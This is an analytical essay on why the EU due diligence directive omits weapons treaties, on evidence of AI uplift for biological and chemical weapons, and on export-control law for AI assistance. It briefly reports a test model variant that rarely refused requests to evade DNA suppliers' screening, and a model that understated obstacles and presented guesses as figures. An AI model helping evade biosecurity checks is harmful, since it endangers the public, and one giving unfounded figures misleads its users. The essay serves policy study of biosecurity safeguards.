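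Governments argued over the directive for several more weeks, mainly about how many companies it should cover. Their representatives endorsed a text on 15 March 2024, as the Council of the European Union told Parliament's legal affairs committee. The threshold for EU companies rose to more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover, and the 2026 amendment raised it again.

### The Council's criteria

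The Council of the European Union explained why it had cut the list in a note to ministers dated 28 November 2022, *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*. The main aim was to make the obligations clear to companies while keeping a sound legal basis. The Annex would include only instruments that all member states had ratified, and only obligations that companies as well as states could observe. Human rights instruments also had to be legally binding and belong to the recognised international minimum.

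The Council explained the ratification rule as a matter of legitimacy. These instruments legally bind only states, so it seemed fairer to hold companies to them if every member state had accepted them first. Both weapons conventions meet the rule because all 27 member states are parties. Resolution 1540 doesn't meet the rule as worded, because states don't ratify Security Council resolutions, but it fits the rule's reasoning better, because every member state has ratified the UN Charter, which makes the resolution binding on all of them.

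This rule now limits changes to the Annex. Under the EU's consolidated text, the Commission can add a reference without going back to the legislators only if all member states have ratified the instrument and its provision falls within a right, prohibition or obligation already in the Annex. The Commission therefore can't add Resolution 1540 this way.

The Council did not apply its rule strictly. It kept the Nagoya Protocol, on sharing the benefits of genetic resources, in the entry on biological diversity, although Italy had signed but never ratified it.

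Whether a company can observe an obligation depends on the provision. Companies can observe the central bans in the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example by not making or selling nerve agents. But a company cannot pass a criminal statute, which Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires of states and Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention may require. Almost everything in Resolution 1540 is also a duty that only a state can carry out, though paragraph 2 also describes the private conduct that states must forbid.

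The international minimum excludes all three instruments because none is a human rights treaty. It also accounts for most of the deletions from the list. Every member state had ratified the treaties on torture, genocide and children's rights, so the ratification rule can't explain why the Council deleted them. But the minimum was negotiable, since the Convention on the Rights of the Child was restored a year later even though it was still not part of the minimum.

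The Council designed the minimum as a test for human rights instruments. For the environmental part, it simply added "a limited number" of further obligations. It wrote no test for treaties that belong to neither part, and the directive had no third part for them. The two weapons conventions therefore met the criteria that applied to all treaties but failed the minimum, which was designed for a different kind of treaty.

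### Turning a state's duty into a company's

The treaties on mercury, pollutants and waste also bind only states, so the drafters had to reword their obligations to apply to companies. Under Article 4(1) of the Minamata Convention on Mercury, for instance, each state party "shall not allow" the manufacture, import or export of the listed products.

The Commission's draft entry covered breaches of a ban on making these products "pursuant to" Article 4(1), without mentioning the state. The Council extended the ban to imports and exports, and replaced "pursuant to" with "interpreted in line with". The second change matters legally because "pursuant to" suggests that the convention itself forbids companies to make these products, which it doesn't. In the Council's version, the prohibition comes from the directive, and the convention only helps to explain what it means.

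Vaguer treaty duties had to be made more specific for companies. The Minamata Convention requires states to take appropriate measures so that mercury waste is managed in an environmentally sound way, which gives a factory manager little guidance. The Council's entry forbids "unlawful" treatment of mercury waste and, for the details, refers to an EU regulation that already binds companies.

The entry on dumping waste at sea, which the Council added, went furthest in turning a duty on states into a prohibition for companies. It refers to Article 210 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which begins, "States shall adopt laws and regulations". Companies cannot adopt laws, so the Council wrote the entry as a prohibition of "unlawful pollution of the marine environment by dumping", to be read together with the law of the country concerned.

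Article 210 has the same form as the central demand of Resolution 1540, which is that states adopt and enforce effective laws. A drafter could have used the same method to write "the prohibition of unlawful assistance in making a chemical weapon, interpreted in line with paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540 and applicable law". The Chemical Weapons Convention would have been even easier to adapt, because its Article I already describes acts that a company could commit.

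An entry against "unlawful" assistance forbids only what national law forbids, and national laws on weapons often require that the helper knew about the weapon. If a company's chatbot helped an attacker without anyone at the company knowing, the assistance might not be unlawful, and the company might not have breached the entry. The mercury entry avoids this problem because it describes the forbidden act directly, without the word "unlawful".

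### The dispute over arms exports

Nobody mentioned the weapons conventions, but governments, members of Parliament and campaigners argued openly about conventional arms. That dispute also affects AI companies, because it helped to settle how far the directive applies to a product after its sale.

The Commission's proposal covered a company's whole value chain, including the use and disposal of its products, and made no exception for arms. A rifle manufacturer might therefore have had to consider what a foreign police force would do with its rifles.

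The Council replaced the "value chain" with a narrower "chain of activities". According to its note of November 2022, member states disagreed on whether to cover the whole value chain or only the supply chain, and the compromise left out the use of products and the provision of services "entirely". The Council also exempted the distribution, transport, storage and disposal of export-controlled weapons and dual-use items. Member states disputed the definition until the last preparatory meeting on 25 November, and some kept their reservations even then.

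Amnesty International objected in December 2022 that European companies could keep selling ammunition, batons and tear gas to governments with poor human rights records. The following March, Amnesty and 39 other organisations called on Parliament and the member states to cover the arms sector fully (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *40 organisations call on Parliament & Member States*, 2023). In Amnesty International's *Joint NGO statement to the European Parliament and EU Member States*, the groups noted that France, Germany, Italy and Spain together made over 21% of the world's arms exports between 2017 and 2021. They asked for the directive to cover the whole arms value chain, treat arms as a high-risk sector, and add the Geneva Conventions and their protocols to its Annex. They did not ask for the Biological or Chemical Weapons Convention to be added.

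The Council's note gives no reason for the exemption. Castellanos-Jankiewicz and Schneider report that governments justified it by pointing to national export controls, under which each state decides what to license. Recital 25 of the final text supports this account. It describes other EU laws as complementing the directive, including the dual-use regulation, under which member states should consider whether goods might be used for internal repression or serious human rights violations. The French Foreign Ministry's *Trade, transport and export of arms and sensitive material* similarly explains that France decides on arms exports using criteria from the treaties and EU rules it has signed up to, and reports to its parliament every year.

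A defender of the exemption could add that a government has intelligence about a foreign buyer that a manufacturer lacks. If the manufacturer also had to judge the sale, it could overrule its own government on foreign policy.

The campaigners replied that a licence does not show that a sale is safe. *Arms and conflict-affected areas in the Corporate Sustainable Due Diligence Directive* (Vanpeperstraete, 2023) gives the example of Heckler & Koch, a German manufacturer that sold rifles to police in the Mexican state of Guerrero between 2006 and 2009. The export authorisation for more than 4,200 rifles rested on intentionally inaccurate certificates about who would use them. In 2014, security forces in Guerrero attacked a group of students, 43 of whom disappeared. In another case, an Italian judge held in March 2023 that the authorities had broken national and international rules by licensing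 an arms company's sales to members of the Saudi-led coalition fighting in Yemen.

These cases weaken the argument that export controls make company checks unnecessary. A UN expert group on business and human rights had also concluded in 2022 that export controls cannot replace due diligence. But the cases do not show that company checks would have worked better, since a manufacturer that supplies false certificates would probably also supply a false risk assessment.

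The dispute also covered software. Vanpeperstraete describes how Syrian intelligence services used surveillance software from German, French and Italian firms to find, arrest and torture government critics. In June 2023, after its inquiry into the Pegasus spyware, Parliament called for strict human rights due diligence on dual-use items. So legislators were already thinking about harm that comes from how customers use software. But they had government customers in mind, and a company can investigate a government before signing a contract in a way that it can't investigate every subscriber.

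Parliament's position on the directive fell short of what the campaigners wanted. It included arms and dual-use items without an exemption, but its due diligence duty ended at the point of sale, and Vanpeperstraete found it unclear whether misuse by end customers would count. Of the institutions, only the Commission clearly wanted companies to answer for how people use their products.

The Council largely prevailed, and its exemption for export-controlled goods remains in the final text. Recital 26 also excludes downstream business partners for a company's services from the chain of activities, so a business that sells answers instead of goods has almost nothing downstream to examine.

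The exemption may be narrower than it looks. Its wording covers only what distributors do and does not mention an arms manufacturer's own operations or its suppliers. *Due diligence in the arms sector*, from the Belgian research institute IPIS, argues that the exemption is "not as clear-cut as it might appear" and warns that member states may apply it differently.

### Why the weapons instruments are missing

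No institution explained why it left out the weapons conventions and Resolution 1540, so any explanation is an inference from how the institutions treated other instruments.

The treaties on mercury, pollutants, waste and dumping bind only states, and the drafters rewrote all of them for the annex. The simplest explanation for leaving out the weapons nonproliferation instruments, that they too bind only states, is therefore inadequate. At most, it explains why Resolution 1540 would have needed some rewriting.

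More plausibly, the drafters saw weapons of mass destruction as a security matter and the directive as a sustainability law. The Council said the directive was meant to help businesses move the EU towards a climate-neutral and green economy, in line with the UN's development goals. Its legal basis lies in company law and the single market, whereas the EU handles disarmament mostly through its foreign and security policy. But the boundary was not fixed, since the Commission included a treaty on organised crime and Parliament proposed the laws of war. Parliament also asked its foreign affairs committee for an opinion, so members who deal with arms control had a chance to raise the subject. None of the security-related treaties remained in the final Annex, which fits this explanation, but the treaties on torture and disability were also dropped, and those are plainly about human rights.

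Another possible reason is that states already had criminal statutes on these weapons and export controls on the materials for making them. The governments relied on export controls when they exempted arms. Germany left weapons treaties off its list even though the federal office that enforces its supply chain act also licenses dual-use exports.

Yet the Annex includes other subjects that existing laws already cover. Forced labour and human trafficking are crimes throughout the EU, and both are in the Annex. The drafters even cited existing EU regulations in the entries on mercury waste and organic pollutants. Governments objected to overlap when they wanted to protect an industry, but they did not apply that objection to the whole list.

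The best-supported explanation is that nobody with influence asked for the weapons instruments to be included. None of the institutions' positions contained them, and the largest campaign on arms did not request them. This is an inference from silence, but the way the list developed makes it likely. The Commission started from the UN's human rights minimum and the German act, neither of which included weapons, and later arguments were mostly about what to remove.

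The companies that legislators had in mind also influenced the list of treaties. The Council's list of high-risk sectors, which is not in the final directive, covered textiles, farming, food, minerals and metals, and negotiators later added construction. It included chemical wholesalers, for whom the Chemical Weapons Convention would have been relevant, but no software companies. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the day before ministers approved the Council's position.

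## What AI adds to a weapon-maker's abilities, 2022 to 2026

In December 2022, when EU ministers settled their position on the due diligence directive, the best-known evidence that AI could help someone make a chemical weapon came from a drug company and did not involve a chatbot. Since then, researchers have found that language models answer expert questions very well and noticeably help people with written plans. In the largest laboratory trial, the models helped novices only a little.

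### Early studies

Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, published the drug-discovery demonstration in March 2022. Their software was normally set to look for medicines and avoid toxic molecules. When they had it look for toxic ones instead, it proposed 40,000 molecules in under six hours, including known nerve agents, none of which the team made. The demonstration showed what AI could design, but it did not measure uplift, because anyone with such a list would still have to obtain ingredients, make a compound and find a way to use it.

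Two studies in early 2024 compared people who had a language model with people who did not. The research institute RAND gave small teams seven weeks to plan a biological attack, some with a language model and the internet and others with only the internet. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI gave planning questions to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, and neither gain was statistically significant.

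Both studies stopped at the written plan, and both used models much weaker than today's.

### Tests of expert knowledge

The Virology Capabilities Test measures whether a model can solve practical problems in a virology laboratory, such as working out why an experiment failed. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), virologists wrote and reviewed the test's 279 questions, which exclude explicitly hazardous material, and 172 of them require interpreting an image. To get a question right, a respondent must pick every correct statement and no incorrect ones, which helps explain why experts average only 22.1%, even on questions in their own field.

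OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44% in April 2025. In September 2026 the AI developer Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, more than two and a half times the experts' average. The figure comes from the model's system card, a report on capabilities and safeguards that developers issue when they release a model. The model also scored 0.81 and 0.87 out of 1 on two longer tasks about planning how to acquire a pathogen. Anthropic treats scores above 0.80 on these tasks as notable.

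These scores show that a model can answer questions written by specialists better than most specialists can, but they do not measure whether a beginner would know what to ask or could carry out the advice.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The largest test of that took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block some answers.

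For eight weeks the participants worked alone on tasks that together model how a laboratory builds a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that gene therapists use to deliver treatments. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to choose. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

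So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to finish. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

The partial results favour AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. For those models and users, a modest benefit is more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely.

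The trial was also easier in some ways than an attacker's work would be. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they did not have to combine the separate tasks into one working project.

### Why the test scores and the trial disagree

The models made serious mistakes that an expert could often have recognized but many of the novices could not. In the DNA task, the models frequently produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI sent in their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but they were no more likely to request the right ones.

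Some laboratory skills are also hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show how to handle cells without contaminating them. The AI group's confidence in the models fell between weeks two and eight, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

Another reason may be that participants used the models poorly. They had four hours of training with AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, although many questions on the Virology Capabilities Test depend on one. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would not have closed the gap.

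Trials that end with a written plan have found larger effects. In a small Anthropic trial in 2025, people who drafted a plan with Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that AI made novices almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus. Both results are consistent with the laboratory trial, because a novice needs more than a feasible plan.

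Written plans have kept improving with newer models. When Anthropic ran a virology planning trial for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, participants' plans averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for plans written with an earlier model. A single critical failure can ruin an experiment, so 4.3 is still a lot.

The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, so it probably understates what a novice could do with a current one. Hong and colleagues warn against treating its results as a worst-case estimate. The trial is still the best evidence on how much of a model's knowledge a beginner can turn into laboratory results, but that amount may change as models get better at reading images and guiding inexperienced users.

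### Safeguards without proof of uplift

Developers had to decide on safeguards before the laboratory trial had produced any results. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, called ASL-3. Its policy required them for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make CBRN weapons. Anthropic wrote in the model's *System card* that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 was capable of this. The safeguards included classifiers that check conversations for dangerous content in real time, and tighter security against theft of the model.

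OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for a user. In the *ChatGPT agent* system card, OpenAI rated the product High for biology and chemistry, which under its framework at the time meant that a model could help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help.

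Both companies acted on a risk they had not proved. The laboratory trial does not show that they were wrong to do so, since even a modest increase in success could matter if many people used the model and only one had to succeed. The decisions also left a written record, which would make it hard for either company to argue later that it could not have foreseen such misuse.

### System cards in 2026

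Anthropic now uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind. Anthropic treats its recent leading models as having reached CB-1, which it describes as a cautious judgement, and says none has reached CB-2.

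The second judgement has become harder to make. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, still placed the models below CB-2, but less clearly than earlier models. It also concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give well-resourced groups significant uplift.

Anthropic asked experts to develop catastrophic scenarios using a version of Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards removed. They rated its uplift from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). Nobody gave it a 4, and the biologists' median was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Of the three chemists mentioned in the model's card, two compared it to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it a 0.

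Such ratings depend on which expert gives them, as the chemists' disagreement shows. Another exercise came closer to measuring whether AI can replace expertise. Five biologists with doctorates, two of them plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists, were each paired with an expert in using language models. Each team had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The specialists' plans scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell them from the generalists' plans, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

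That help was substantial, but it went to trained scientists. When Anthropic's science fellows, who were less specialised than its expert panel, tried to design a dangerous agent, reviewers found the plans only marginally feasible because of large gaps in the laboratory and practical steps. The model's answers also understated obstacles until someone challenged them, and some of its figures turned out to be guesses. Users who knew the subject caught more of these errors, which is consistent with what happened to the novices in the laboratory trial.

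Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did somewhat better. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card, quotes the graders' estimate that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not reached CB-2, but wanted Anthropic to say what result would have led it to the opposite conclusion.

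Outside reviewers urged Anthropic, in MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, to run larger trials with people, develop new CB-2 tests with third parties and commission independent assessments. Their call for independence has some force, because the company that decides whether a model has crossed a threshold also sells the model. But better tests would still require judgement, since researchers cannot ethically test the last steps towards a weapon.

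OpenAI rated its latest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, High for biological and chemical capability, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes separate tests for a higher level, Critical. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, found Astra highly capable but saw no distinct jump in biology over earlier models, which supports the view that progress in this area was gradual.

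Google DeepMind also tests its models for CBRN uplift. In its November 2025 *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, the company said it would keep looking for further ways its models could plausibly give meaningful uplift.

### Hosted and downloadable models

These findings describe what a model can do, but a developer's ability to prevent misuse depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer owns or rents. Every question and answer passes through those computers, so the developer can block an answer, keep a record, close an account or change the safeguards after release.

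Anthropic's Fable models show how much control this gives, since the company loosened Fable 5's safeguards after launch without having to recall anything. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the model launched with almost all biology questions blocked because people who want to do harm can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. In August 2026 Anthropic cut those blocks by about 85%, mainly to stop turning away legitimate users, but kept them for dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

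A developer can also give different people different versions of the same hosted model. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations that want Mythos for biomedical research must apply for access.

Safeguards on a hosted model can still fail. SecureBio tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra without the separate classifiers that screen conversations, and found that it rarely refused requests to help evade DNA suppliers' checks on orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every such request. Variants with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout. Developers use several layers of protection because one can fail, and they can correct a hosted model quickly once someone finds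 a fault.

A downloadable model is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, are available to the public. Anyone with suitable computers can run it privately, without the developer seeing the questions or answers. Before release, the developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can later train those refusals away. The developer also cannot recall copies people already have. Its main opportunity to prevent misuse therefore comes before release, when it chooses the training data, tests the model and decides whether to publish the weights.

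Developers differ greatly in how much of this testing they do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared seven companies and listed more than ten biological and chemical evaluations for Claude Opus 4, but none for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. OpenAI was more cautious with its own downloadable models, gpt-oss. Before releasing them in August 2025, it trained the larger one to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. That version still did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI rated below High.

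The boundary between open-weight models and models run as online services is not always clear, because one company can publish a model's weights and another can run the model as a service. The second company then sees the conversations and can block them, although it did not develop the model.

### Four kinds of help

"Help" covers several activities that the law may treat differently. In the chatbot example, the model might explain how a toxic chemical works, diagnose a failed attempt to make one, design a new one or carry out some of the steps itself. Hosted models can provide all four kinds of help, and downloaded models can provide them to varying degrees.

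**Explaining** means giving facts or describing a process. This usually adds the least, because much of the information is already in textbooks or online, though a model can save time by gathering and ordering scattered facts. A hosted model's explanation passes through the developer's servers, but a downloaded model, even an older one, can give much the same explanation offline.

**Troubleshooting** means working out why something went wrong and what to try next. The Virology Capabilities Test measures this skill, and the laboratory trial suggests that novices get some benefit from AI help with it. Because the help is specific to the user's problem, it can replace advice that a beginner would otherwise need from an experienced colleague. Troubleshooting may also take many messages over several days. A developer that hosts its model could notice a pattern across them even if each message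 looks harmless, but it can't see messages sent to a downloaded model. Downloaded models can also troubleshoot, though how well depends on the model and whether it can read images.

**Designing** means proposing something new, such as a molecule or genetic sequence. General-purpose models have become good at parts of this. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 had two hours to predict how well short genetic sequences would work and to design better ones. It did better than at least three-quarters of the 57 skilled people who had tried the task, and one of its eight prediction attempts beat them all. But it rarely produced original ideas in the open-ended exercises. A promising design also still needs laboratory work to show that it functions.

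Much design work never reaches a chatbot company's servers. Urbina and colleagues used their own specialised software, and scientists can download many tools that predict how proteins or molecules behave, some small enough to run on a single computer. A general-purpose model can help someone choose such a tool and interpret its results, but then only part of the work passes through the hosted model. Developers sometimes restrict access to specialised models. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) describes a life sciences model that the company offers under "trust-based access", with separate tests for troubleshooting and for biological prediction.

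**Acting as an agent** means carrying out steps instead of only advising on them, for example by searching databases, running design software, placing orders or controlling laboratory equipment. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an evaluation in which the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and plan how to check the results. A person who lacks the skill to use certain software, or the patience to contact dozens of suppliers, could hand that work to an agent.

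If the developer hosts the agent, the developer's system chooses each step and may carry it out on the developer's computers, as ChatGPT agent does when it uses a remote browser. The developer can then observe more than in an ordinary conversation, and its role is harder to describe as merely supplying information. Someone can also run an agent from downloaded weights without the developer's knowledge. But that agent must still go through other parties to obtain materials or use a commercial laboratory, so a chemical supplier or DNA company might detect activity that the developer cannot see.

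## Whether weapons treaties and export controls cover AI assistance, 2004 to 2026

The Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention and Resolution 1540 all predate AI models that can help someone make a weapon. Whether they cover that help depends mainly on the words "assist" and "technology", which their drafters chose with factories, shipments and human advisers in mind. Export control law defines "technology" in more detail, and its definition fits a chatbot's answers better than it fits the model that produces them.

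### Whether a company can assist without knowing it

The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on assisting, encouraging or inducing anyone "in any way" mentions neither knowledge nor intent. Read literally, it would make a state responsible whenever a chatbot run by one of its ministries helped someone make a nerve agent, even if officials did not know.

That reading is hard to defend. "Assist" appears alongside "encourage" and "induce", which nobody does by accident. "In any way" describes the form of the help, such as money or advice, and doesn't address the helper's state of mind. The convention also has separate rules on the chemical industry, which would be much less necessary if every sale to a disguised attacker already counted as assistance.

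General international law also makes it likely that "assist" requires knowledge of the weapons purpose. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission finished in 2001, a state that aids another state's wrongful act is responsible only if it knows the circumstances. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that complicity in genocide requires at least awareness of the perpetrator's specific intent. Neither rule was written for companies. A state's own law can still cover assistance given without that knowledge, as Germany's does for gross carelessness.

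It is less clear how specific the knowledge must be. A large AI developer knows that some of its users may want to make weapons, but not which ones. The US Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google because the group used their platforms. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had offered the same service to everyone, and the family had not shown that the companies knowingly gave substantial help to that attack.

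An AI developer's position is somewhat weaker than Twitter's, because a model writes a new answer to the attacker's own problem rather than carrying what users write. But the model answers automatically, and the Court's reasoning would still help a developer that had no warning about the particular user. It would help much less if employees had read the conversations and left the account open.

### Answers, weights and "related materials"

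Technology counts as "related materials" under Resolution 1540 only if a relevant treaty, multilateral arrangement or national control list covers it, and it could be used in designing, developing, producing or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery.

A capable model's weights probably meet the first condition, since "could be used" is easy to satisfy, but they usually fail the second. Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, writes that AI on its own is generally not a controlled item and comes under control only where it involves one. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, for instance, defines controlled technology as information required to develop, produce or use an item on its lists. In Kim's example, an engineer who writes software to detect faults in equipment for making controlled materials may be transferring such technology, although the same techniques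 have many civilian uses.

A chatbot's answer can fit this definition. If a control list includes a pathogen and the technology for producing it, detailed instructions for growing that pathogen are the kind of information the list covers, whether a person or a model wrote them.

It is harder to say whether the controls cover a model's weights. The weights are numbers, and they contain the instructions only in the sense that a user can extract them with the right questions. Control lists also tend to cover only the part of a technology that is peculiarly responsible for what makes an item sensitive, and a general-purpose model's weights are equally responsible for its other abilities, such as writing poems and giving tax advice. A model trained specially on data about listed pathogens would be a stronger candidate for control.

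A government can change this result by adding model weights to its national control list. The weights can then become related materials for its own duties under the resolution, without a Security Council vote. Other states probably would not have to control them too, because that would let one government write export law for the other 192 UN members.

### A model with countless lawful purposes

The general purpose criterion applies only to toxic chemicals, biological agents and toxins, though it might seem well suited to AI, which, like a chemical, is harmless or dangerous depending on the user's purpose. The conventions also cover equipment, but only equipment designed for using the weapons, which a chatbot is not.

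Extending the criterion to models would require deciding whose purpose counts. Almost every general-purpose model would be lawful if the developer's purpose counted. If the user's purpose counted, the same model would be lawful in one conversation and prohibited in another at the same time, and the developer couldn't tell from the model itself which rule applied.

The criterion does apply to new substances that a model designs. When Urbina and colleagues' software proposed thousands of toxic molecules, many were not on any list, yet any of them would be a chemical weapon if someone made it to poison people. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have similarly affirmed at review conferences that it covers artificially created agents, however they are made. An attacker therefore gains no legal advantage from a new design. Whoever makes the weapon has broken the rule, but the criterion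 does not settle whether the model's developer has too.

### Proposals to change Resolution 1540

Several researchers have argued that the resolution has fallen behind the technology. Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, writes that dual-use technologies "seem to be excluded" because the resolution's provisions concern items whose specific purpose is to spread these weapons. This is true only of means of delivery, which must be "specially designed" to deliver the weapons. Related materials only have to be usable for a weapon, and states have controlled dual-use chemicals and equipment under that heading for two decades. The resolution instead leaves out technology that nobody has put on a list.

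Punzi's point about delivery is sounder, because an autonomous guidance system designed to spread a nerve agent could count as part of a means of delivery, though a chatbot that explains wind patterns could not. Punzi also suggests that generative AI might itself become a weapon of mass destruction, through propaganda and political manipulation. That would require a new definition, since Resolution 1540 covers only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

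Nicolini, in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, argues that the resolution does not cover AI, software or any digital technology, and proposes either amending it or adopting a new one. The resolution names none of these, but "technology" has no exception for digital forms, and the control lists that the definition relies on already include software. Nicolini is more convincing on enforcement, because a state can lock up fissile material, whereas anyone with a copy of a model can duplicate and send it at almost no cost.

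Nicolini's study is about autonomous weapons, with the drones used in Libya as its case, and it expressly excludes AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction, so it is weak evidence that chatbot assistance requires a new resolution. Adding an entry to a control list is also easier than amending the resolution, which would be slow because it needs the votes of nine of the Council's fifteen members and no veto from any of the five permanent members.

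Officials assessing an export usually consider the item's potential for weapons use, its destination, the stated end use and the end user. Kim argues that AI makes the first three less informative. The item is hard to define. When the US government restricted software for analysing satellite and other geospatial images in 2020, its criteria included a widely used kind of neural network, and companies such as ride-hailing services complained that this merely described a common technique. Destination matters less because users can reach cloud services from anywhere. The stated end use is unreliable because the buyer can retrain the model. Kim cites a 2023 study that adapted a surveillance model trained on daytime images to work at night, using only a set of infrared images. That leaves the end user as the main sign of risk.

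The argument works well when a developer transfers a model under contract to a known buyer, but less well for the two ways most people get AI. A company that publishes weights for anyone to download has no end user to check. A company that hosts its model often has only a subscriber's name and payment card, but it can see what the subscriber asks. For a hosted model, use may therefore be a better warning than identity, particularly when the user is a lone attacker with no record.

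Kim also warns that checks on end users could turn a resolution about non-state actors into a tool of rivalry between states, because governments rarely agree on who is dangerous beyond the best-known terrorist groups. A US order in June 2026 that cut off users by nationality gives some support to that concern.

### The EU Dual-Use Regulation

EU countries control related materials mainly through *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), usually called the Dual-Use Regulation. It applies directly to exporters, without national laws to transpose it.

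An exporter must first check the list in Annex I, which includes pathogens such as anthrax bacteria, ingredients for chemical weapons, equipment such as fermenters, and software and technology connected to listed goods. (Nerve agents are on a separate military list.) "Technology" means specific information needed to develop, produce or use goods, and can be data or assistance. Exporting a listed item requires a licence even if the exporter has no reason to suspect the customer.

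Goods have to cross a border to count as an export, but the definition reproduced by EU Monitor also covers sending software or technology electronically to a destination outside the EU's customs territory. This includes "making available in an electronic form" to people there. Putting a controlled file on a server that foreign customers can use may therefore count as an export, even before anyone downloads it.

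If the item is not on the list, Article 4, the regulation's catch-all control, may still apply. The exporter needs a licence if the authorities have informed it that the item is or may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. If the exporter is itself aware that the item is intended for such weapons, it must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. Member states may also require a licence where an exporter has grounds to suspect this.

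Article 8 covers technical assistance, which includes instruction, advice and passing on working knowledge by electronic means. A chatbot's help fits that description well, but the basic rule applies only to assistance related to listed items. According to Bird & Bird's *New EU export controls*, a provider needs a licence when the authority has informed it about the items' intended use. A provider that is aware of a weapons use must notify the authority. Assistance to several allied countries, including the United States and Japan, is exempt.

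Member states can extend Article 8 to unlisted items or to cases of suspicion, so whether it applies to a particular company may vary by country. The European Union's *Information Note* (2026) lists the measures member states have taken under these provisions.

Finally, controls on listed technology do not apply to basic scientific research or to information "in the public domain", meaning information available without restrictions on its further dissemination. Copyright alone does not count as a restriction. Article 8 has a matching exemption for technical assistance.

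### How the regulation applies to a hosted model

Which export controls apply, if any, often depends on where the company, its servers and the user are. If a company in France runs the chatbot and the subscriber planning a chemical attack lives in Germany, there is normally no export. The regulation restricts transfers within the EU only for a short list of especially sensitive items. If an American company answers from servers in the United States, any export leaves from there and American law applies.

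If the company is instead French and the subscriber is in Brazil, an answer containing specific information necessary to produce a listed pathogen could be an unlicensed export. The company's ignorance of the plan would not remove the need for a licence, but punishment would depend on national law, which may require intent or carelessness. Because no company could apply for a licence before each answer, companies comply in practice by blocking such answers. The biology filters that developers describe as safety measures can therefore also prevent export violations.

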